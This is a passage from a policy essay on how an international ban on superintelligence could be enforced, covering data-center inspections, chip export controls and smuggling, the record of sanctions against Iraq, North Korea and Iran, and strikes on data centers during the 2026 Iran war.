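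Training leaves evidence because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks. Ordinary use of a finished model, called inference, needs much less communication. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could divide a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips and limit the connections between the groups, so that the chips could still answer users' questions but could no longer train a large model together.

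That restriction would not stop an existing model from doing AI research, since that research is also inference. A model that looks for a faster way to multiply matrices might be helping a weather service or designing a better training method, and the chips behave the same way in both cases. Inspectors would have to read the requests and understand what they were for. AI companies already scan requests for attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how many they miss, and a government running its own copy of a model could remove the scanner.

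The experiments that follow can also be small. A member of MIRI's team cites early research finding that about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Nobody has to declare a cluster of that size, and it is large enough to run some capable models. The weights of DeepSeek's R1, for example, take up about 700 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek has published those weights, so it is no longer possible to destroy every copy.

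Under the draft, inspectors would therefore watch for the results of research. Any monitored run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This should stop a cheat from testing new ideas at scale on declared chips, but not on hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check for such research, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organizations. Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. This made good sense when a project needed a few hundred people with rare skills, but it will catch less if a government needs only a dozen people and a very good model.

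### What inspectors found in Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb in undeclared buildings, some in the same complex the inspectors visited. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programs. The IAEA led the nuclear search, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

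The new inspectors had far greater powers and found a great deal. In June 1991, acting on intelligence, they went to a military base near Fallujah, where soldiers refused to let them in. Some of them saw trucks leaving by another exit, chased the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The trucks were carrying huge magnets for enriching uranium. Computer servers would be harder to spot in transit because the trucks carrying them would look like any others.

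Inspectors took longer to uncover Iraq's biological weapons program. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq admitted to an offensive program in July 1995. A senior official's defection the next month produced many more documents. The case is good evidence that sales records and human sources, the methods a ban on superintelligence would use, can expose a secret program, but not that they work quickly, since the search took four years in a defeated country under severe sanctions.

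North Korea gave the inspectors less time. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples from North Korea's declared nuclear facilities and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of holding waste from the separation. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal before it took effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production, but the inspectors never got into the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

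The IAEA did its job in this case. It found the discrepancy, asked to inspect the right sites, and reported the refusal to the Security Council 13 years before the test. Governments knew enough to act but could not agree on anything that would stop the program. With a hidden data center, they might have only months, so they would need to decide beforehand how to respond if a state refused an inspection.

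### An inspection power that nobody has used

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rule of any worldwide arms treaty. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft instead requires consensus, so an AI inspection would not happen if members were silent or divided.

By all public accounts, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although governments have accused one another of cheating many times. In Syria's case, the convention's inspectorate used fact-finding missions and other procedures instead. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence and may retaliate with its own request. Changing the MIRI draft's voting rule would remove one obstacle,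 but governments might still be reluctant to request inspections.

Inspections that need no accusation avoid this problem. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. The MIRI draft's inspectors would have similar routine access to declared data centers. The drafters could extend this by letting the United States and China each choose a fixed number of undeclared sites for inspection every year, without a vote or a stated reason.

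States would then have to agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to an article in War on the Rocks, these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government could tolerate, not a seismologist's calculation. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A ban on superintelligence could not so easily leave out small data centers once they became dangerous.

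### Spying, false alarms and military secrets

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body, to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services, as Iraq had long alleged. Inspectors at an AI training site would be close to the weights of a leading model, which are even more valuable and fit on a few hard drives. The MIRI draft prohibits inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training site and lets the host reject individual inspectors.

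Technology could reduce the risk further. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special-purpose monitoring devices and a data center that both sides have checked, where computers could test a state's claims without revealing its secrets. The paper predicts that governments could verify AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, they would have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and switching the chips off. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, but these measures would help little in a data center, where inspectors need to examine the computers themselves.

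False alarms are unavoidable, because bitcoin mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also use steady power around the clock. Inspections are the best way to resolve them. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated a visit, alongside a large shipment of food aid, and its inspectors found empty tunnels. But inspections can prevent a mistaken war only if governments are prepared to believe the inspectors. By the time the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, UN inspectors had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but not the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that Washington gave as a reason for war, which turned out not to exist.

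Too many false alarms can also help a state cheat. A critic of one verification scheme observed that a state might keep its violations within the normal range of errors until inspectors got used to dismissing them. Better sensors would narrow that range, and independent evidence would help inspectors decide which alarms to pursue. An unusual electricity bill is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger if the same company bought 2,000 chips that it can't show inspectors.

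Military sites raise the hardest objection to inspections, because armed forces use AI legitimately and will not show foreigners everything they do with it. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visits at sensitive data centers. That might persuade generals to accept the treaty, but it would also make military bases the best places to cheat.

Inspectors could learn something about a military data center without entering it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors waited outside each other's former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. At a data center, inspectors could measure the power lines and look for private generators. By Parshall's figures, 1,000 H100s with cooling need about 1.6 MW, so a base with a smaller supply could not run that many. Many large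 bases use more than that for other purposes, so inspectors there could only set an upper limit on the number of chips.

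## Would sanctions and chip controls stop a determined state?

If inspectors find a secret project, or a government refuses to admit them, other states can try economic measures before they use force. These measures can work by denial or by pressure. Denial keeps a state from getting the chips it needs, which can work even if its leaders would accept any hardship to get superintelligence. If the state already has the chips, pressure can still work by doing so much economic harm that its leaders give up the project. American export controls on China are the best test of denial so far, and the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran are the closest tests of pressure.

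### Why denial works best early

A state that wants to make its own AI chips needs good designs, a factory, ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. MIRI points out that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for this memory. A country that lacks any one of these inputs will struggle to make competitive chips, so a few governments acting together could stop almost everyone else from getting new ones.

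Export controls do nothing about the chips a state already owns, and those stocks are growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a ban that began two years from now would have to cover roughly six times as much computing power as one that began today.

MIRI replies that an outsider's stock would shrink as chips break and go out of date, but chips break slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9% of its chips a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the surviving 91% could do after one year what would have taken 2.7 times the original cluster at the start. Outdated chips also matter less to a state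 breaking a ban than to a company with competitors, because the state only needs chips good enough to develop the banned AI.

### What American controls have done to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China since October 2022. China has responded by making its own chips, mostly through Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about six million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 4% of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because its manufacturer cannot buy the best lithography machines and Chinese replacements probably won't be ready before then. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate,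 that Huawei's output this year will be 1% to 2% of America's.

These ratios matter a lot in a commercial race, but a ban depends on absolute numbers. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, so 1.5 million of them would equal about 750,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 39 days if Huawei could connect them all. The controls have kept China far behind Nvidia, but not below a level that might be dangerous. They have also helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. Huawei and its competitor Cambricon are set to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreats, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

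Smuggling has brought in nearly as much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million and combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second estimates how many dealers sell banned chips inside China, where the trade is legal, and how many chips each one sells. Their medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but the first method depends heavily on a guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light.

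Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking advanced chips to China. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several buyers, and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules.

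Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its boxes and that Nvidia then stopped selling to it, but that he had seen no proof of smuggling (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Within days, the Justice Department linked the company to a multibillion-dollar smuggling scheme (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Megaspeed denies smuggling.

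Chinese companies can sometimes rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and let Alibaba and others use them over the internet, which American rules generally allow. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A ban could end these rentals fairly easily, since its members would already be monitoring who uses their data centers. Smuggling would be harder to stop, though some of the alleged cases were conspicuous. One Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts in a country whose data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

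### A small gap, for a particular reason

All this has left Chinese developers with far fewer chips than their American competitors, but their models are only months behind. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Stanford University's AI Index concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. These findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

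The gap is larger on harder tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Four years of controls have delayed China by only seven or eight months, but a shortage of chips might delay a state defecting from a ban for much longer, though the record so far doesn't show how much. China has been able to follow the American companies. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have become more efficient and that US agencies accuse six of them of training on American models. Under a ban, the American companies would have stopped, so a defector would have no newer model to copy and would have to run the failed experiments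 itself.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea succeeded in building nuclear weapons, which makes it an odd choice for MIRI to cite as a good example of how the world can deal with a state that pursues dangerous technology. MIRI cites it because most countries imposed crippling sanctions on it.

Sanctions on North Korea failed partly because they came late. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the UN Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until after its first nuclear test, in October 2006. The Council tightened them after each of the next five tests, in 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017, but only in 2016 and 2017 did it start to cut off the country's main exports, such as coal. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86% in 2018, but by then North Korea had already tested its most powerful bomb, and it kept its arsenal.

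The North Korean case shows that severe sanctions are unlikely to make a state disarm once it has built its weapon. They might have worked better in 2003, but China, which accounted for much of North Korea's trade, did not want its neighbor to collapse. The sanctions also became harder to enforce once a powerful state wanted something from North Korea. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

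Iran is the more encouraging case. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium. It had about 19,000 by 2013. Real pressure began in 2012, when the European Union banned Iranian oil and the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Oil exports roughly halved. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and Iran signed an interim nuclear deal that November.

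Under the full agreement of July 2015, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and gave up about 97% of its enriched uranium. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

The Iran nuclear deal came more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, and the interim agreement came 16 months after the oil embargo began. The deal also depended on a promise of American sanctions relief, which President Trump broke in 2018 when he left the deal and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium close to weapons grade by 2021, even though American sanctions were harsher than before the deal. Israel and the United States later bombed its nuclear sites. Sanctions had worked when Iran's leaders expected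 to get something for complying. Members of an AI ban would need to be equally clear about what a defector gets if it stops, and their later governments would have to honor the offer.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known attempt to measure the success of sanctions. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target gave in and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. In their 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases met that threshold, or about a third.

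In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 reported successes and accepted only five. He judged that force, used directly or indirectly, had decided the outcome in 18 cases. In his view, the target had never made the concession in eight others, six were not economic sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. The five remaining successes are about 4% of all the sanctions cases in the original study.

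Elliott objected that the book had never claimed that sanctions succeed alone, since governments usually combine them with other measures. For a ban on superintelligence, Pape's count suggests that sanctions are a bad substitute for force, but the original count suggests that they are still worth trying as one step among several, which is their role in the MIRI draft.

Success also depends on how much the sanctions demand. In the 2007 edition, sanctions that sought a modest policy change worked about half the time, while those that sought a major one worked about 30% of the time. Giving up superintelligence would be a major change for any government that had decided to build it.

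These figures may make sanctions look worse than they are, because the most successful threats never have to be carried out, so they are easy to miss. In 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, after the United States and Canada threatened to withhold help with its civilian reactors. South Korea depended on American protection and had not yet built anything. A mid-sized country that was only considering a secret AI project might respond the same way.

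### Speed, size and temptation

Critics of sanctions say they take years to work, while an AI project might take months. Governments can impose them quickly. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, but the war continued. Agreeing on penalties in advance, as the coalition proposal recommends, would save the weeks governments spend arguing, but it would not make the target's leaders change their minds any sooner.

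Whether that is too slow depends on how many chips the state has. If a dangerous project needs 10²⁷ FLOP and sanctions take 16 months to work, as the oil embargo on Iran did, a state could finish first only if it had more than about 60,000 H100s. With 10,000, it would need eight years, which would give other states time to try several rounds of sanctions. Better algorithms would reduce both the chips and the time needed, but chip controls and sanctions would still work best together, because a shortage of chips gives sanctions more time to take effect.

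Leaders who expect decisive power from superintelligence may not care how much sanctions hurt. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass to get one of their own. Pakistan got one despite American sanctions. Leaders seeking superintelligence may also expect it to let them end the sanctions by force, which would make the hardship look temporary. Sanctions are therefore least effective against the leaders who are most confident of success. They can still influence the people around those leaders, such as generals, bankers and company owners who doubt that superintelligence will deliver such power and are already losing money. Chip controls don't depend on changing anyone's mind, because they work by denying the state the hardware it needs.

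Large economies are harder to sanction. The United States and China together produce more than 40% of the world's economic output, and most countries trade heavily with both. Either can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need and that are refined mostly in China. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the restrictions for a year and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. A group of smaller states is unlikely to isolate China completely if the United States could not keep one export rule in place.

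Cutting off chips would not stop China or the United States in time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to Chinese users at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including what they rent from Western cloud companies. Half of that could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about three weeks, if China could link that many chips. The United States has far more, but it relies on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for new chips and the machines to make them. Those three could slow the growth of its computing power for years, but they depend on American protection and might not dare to.

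States that impose sanctions may also lift them for profit or another goal. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program in 1979, then restored it in 1981 to get Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a stronger version of the H100, to China for a share of the revenue, then tightened its controls again in November 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China under the December 2025 policy, far fewer than smugglers had brought in.

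A government that feared superintelligence would have a stronger reason to maintain export controls than one protecting a commercial lead. Chip companies would not share that reason, since each could make billions from a customer that nobody else will supply. Member states would therefore have to watch their own exporters as closely as they watch the defector. The Korea Times reports that two bills with bipartisan support in Congress, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would tighten American controls on chip exports. Judging from the hearing, they might be needed, because Nvidia's own checks failed to stop the smuggling.

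### Can a ban work without every country?

MIRI argues that sanctions and chip controls can stop a determined state, provided that the ban's members include the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply chain. States outside the ban could not make or buy advanced chips. They could not rent them either, because members would monitor every large cluster on their own territory. They would also struggle to hire researchers. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would get paid work on safer projects, which would make them more expensive to recruit.

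MIRI also wants to give outsiders reasons to join. Members would share supervised computing power with new parties, and richer members would pay much of the cost of monitoring. Members would also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, so that careless foreign companies could not undercut their own.

Sanctions and chip controls are a good plan for dealing with countries that start with few chips, as most do. If such a country smuggled in 6,600 H100-equivalents, 1% of China's stock, it would need about 12 years for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Even that many chips would probably be hard to get, because China, where dealers can now legally sell banned chips, would be helping to stop the trade. North Korea could keep defying sanctions, as it has for 20 years, and still not come close to superintelligence with today's methods.

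The plan covers other defectors less well. A country outside the two superpowers that already has a large stock of chips could use them at once, so MIRI considers it vital that such countries join. It expects trade and access to AI to persuade most of them, and proposes sanctions for the rest. A member that withdraws would be required to disable its clusters, but export controls cannot force it to. The coalition would lack the company that designs most of the chips if the United States stayed out, or the country best able to replace those chips if China did.

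MIRI admits that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Other members might then leave the agreement and join the race, unless they were sure they could stop the project. MIRI accepts that outsiders could eventually find algorithms good enough to make up for their lack of chips, but thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years. That estimate may be too optimistic now that a few hundred chips can run a published model day and night to look for better algorithms.

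## Would sabotage and strikes on data centers work?

If sanctions and chip controls fail, other states can still break the defecting state's AI computers secretly or destroy them openly. An attack might end the project, delay it, or frighten the government into giving up. Ending it is hardest, because the state keeps its engineers and can try again. A delay helps only if other states use the time, for example to let sanctions take effect or to attack again before the project recovers. No government is known to have attacked a data center to stop another from developing AI, so most of the evidence comes from attacks on weapons programs.

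### Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad that Yudkowsky cites as a precedent. Iraq never rebuilt it. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Many people still regard the raid as a model success.

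The raid may have made things worse. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no secret weapons program before the attack and started one because of it. Iraq replaced a reactor that everyone knew about with buildings that inspectors did not know to look for. The new program had to use a slower and more difficult method and wasted a great deal of effort, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The magnets that inspectors photographed near Fallujah in 1991 came from this program.

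In Operation Desert Fox, from December 16 to 19, 1998, the United States and Britain bombed about 100 Iraqi sites because Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors. American commanders estimated that they had set back Iraq's missile program by at least a year. But the inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out until November 2002. During those four years, the United States had to guess what weapons Iraq had, and its guesses were poor. Braut-Hegghammer calls the air strikes on Iraq between 1991 and 2003 "largely ineffectual".

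Syria is the best example of a single strike working. On September 6, 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, so Syria could pretend that it had lost nothing important, and Syria did not retaliate. Chellaney (2025) argues in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. Syria's ambitions may have survived, but it is not known to have built another reactor, and the Assad government fell in 2024 without a bomb.

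Syria and Iraq differed mainly in what they could replace. Syria had one reactor, a foreign supplier and few experts of its own, while Iraq had oil money and a large corps of engineers. A small state with one cluster of smuggled chips would be in Syria's position, but China could replace lost chips more easily because it makes its own.

### Secret sabotage

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant break while the control room showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The worm also spread to computers around the world, and security researchers discovered it in 2010.

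Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's intelligence agency Mossad, said that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015, after a series of setbacks that included sabotage. Yet Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew throughout 2010, and three years later the country had twice as many centrifuges as before the attack.

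*Superintelligence Strategy* describes similar covert operations that degrade an AI training run. Engineers might mistake such sabotage for ordinary trouble at first, since faulty chips often interrupt large runs. But engineers regularly save copies of the weights during training, so when they discover the sabotage, they can return to the last good copy. They lose only the work done since then and the time spent checking their machines.

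Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, as the Syrian case suggests, but it also weakens deterrence. A government that blames its chip supplier for the breakdowns does not learn that other states object to its project. Once it discovers the sabotage, it has reason to build defenses and hit back. Iran expanded its hacking forces after Stuxnet, and American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

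### Iran since 2025

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Officials soon gave very different estimates of the damage. The leaked estimate in this table comes from Just Security and the others from the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

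| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary report | The strikes set the program back by months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 25 | They set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons by "many years" |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 29 | Iran could resume enriching uranium in months |
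| Pentagon, July 2 | One to two years |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Iran could take years to rebuild three large plants and still enrich uranium somewhere else within months. The most relevant measure for a defecting state is breakout time. According to Middle East Eye (2026), American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months before the June 2025 attack, and in nine months to a year after it. By those estimates, the attack added three to nine months.

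The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported that after two months of fighting, American intelligence had not changed its estimate. A White House spokeswoman responded that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities (JNS, 2026). Even if that is true of the buildings, we would still not know what happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched.

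Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) describes Iran's enriched uranium as the biggest uncertainty. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan store through a narrow opening.

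Iran also has centrifuges and people who know how to build more. In July, former Israeli security officials still counted this expertise among Iran's assets, according to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026). By November, the nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai thought the strikes had delayed the program significantly but Iran had the resources to rebuild it, according to Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026). Some of that rebuilding may be underground. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

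The attacks have also led to inspectors losing access to the Iranian nuclear facilities that were hit. Before June 2025, the IAEA could state the size of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% to a tenth of a kilogram. A year later, it had no information about the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

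On November 16 Iran said it would keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war permanently ended. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that requests for access might be a way to learn how well American bombs had worked. The IAEA does not know exactly where one new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Stephen's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* finds no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb. But nobody can rule it out, so governments may have to choose between trusting Iran and bombing it again.

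A coalition enforcing a ban on superintelligence could face the same choice. If it bombed a state's declared data center and the state then expelled the inspectors, the coalition would have destroyed some chips and lost track of the rest. That might be worthwhile if nearly all the state's chips were in the building, but probably not if only half were.

### How data centers differ from nuclear sites

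Data centers are in some ways easier targets than nuclear reactors. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) quotes an insurance executive who describes them as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, which owners can do little to protect against bombs and drones. Bombing a data center also would not spread radioactive material. Israel attacked the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they started operating to avoid that risk.

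The chips are also harder to replace than most nuclear equipment. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but almost every country has to import advanced AI chips. This is the strongest reason to think strikes might work better against AI than they have against Iran's nuclear program, though it depends on chip controls, which have let many chips through so far.

A trained model is much easier to protect from attack than enriched uranium. Iran cannot duplicate its uranium stockpile, but an engineer can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives and put them in a safe. Attackers would have to find every copy, and they could never be sure they had. The state's researchers would also remember which methods had worked. Bombing could destroy the chips a state uses to train and run its models, but probably not the models themselves.

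A state that expected an attack could spread its chips among many buildings. Training would be slower, but no single strike could stop it. Each extra site would need power, cooling and staff, so intelligence agencies would have more chances to discover part of the project.

A defector could also build underground. A Norwegian company already runs a data center in a former mine and cools it with water from a fjord. By Parshall's figures, 100,000 H100s and their cooling would draw about 160 megawatts, nearly all of which would leave the mountain as heat, so burying a cluster of that size would protect it better than it would hide it. If the site were deep enough, other states might need American help to destroy it, because only the United States has the heavy bombs that it used on Fordow.

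An attack would kill fewer people if data centers were far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, but a government that feared an attack would have a reason to build them near civilians. It might put the chips beside a hospital, or in a commercial data center that also served banks and hospitals, where an attack could disrupt those services too.

### Attacks on data centers in the 2026 war

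Nobody had used physical force against public cloud data centers until March 1, 2026, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. That morning Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). In some buildings, water from fire suppression did further damage.

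Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf at first disrupted about 60 AWS services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and some banking and payment systems stopped working. Cloud companies normally keep spare capacity in separate buildings in case one fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this backup failed because Iran had damaged several sites at once.

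Both sides then attacked more data centers. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech also lists another drone strike on Amazon in Bahrain on April 1 and an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. On July 21 Iran fired missiles at Amazon's Bahrain site. By early August, Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centers, according to Goldman.

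Of these attacks, an Israeli-American strike on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on April 6 came closest to a national AI project. It damaged a data center that supports Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). An economics professor told a reporter that all the university's web services were down and that it was "a purely academic institution" (Associated Press' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026)). Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at Iranian universities, and there is no sign that it wanted to slow AI research.

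Amazon's repairs have been slow. At the end of April, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted, and the company expected recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon gave no date for a full recovery, and the Emirates are considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

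A few cheap drones disabled buildings for more than six months, but most of the customers' work survived, and they could move it to Amazon's working data centers in dozens of other places. A state under a strict chip embargo would have the backups but might have nowhere to run them.

### How much time a strike would buy

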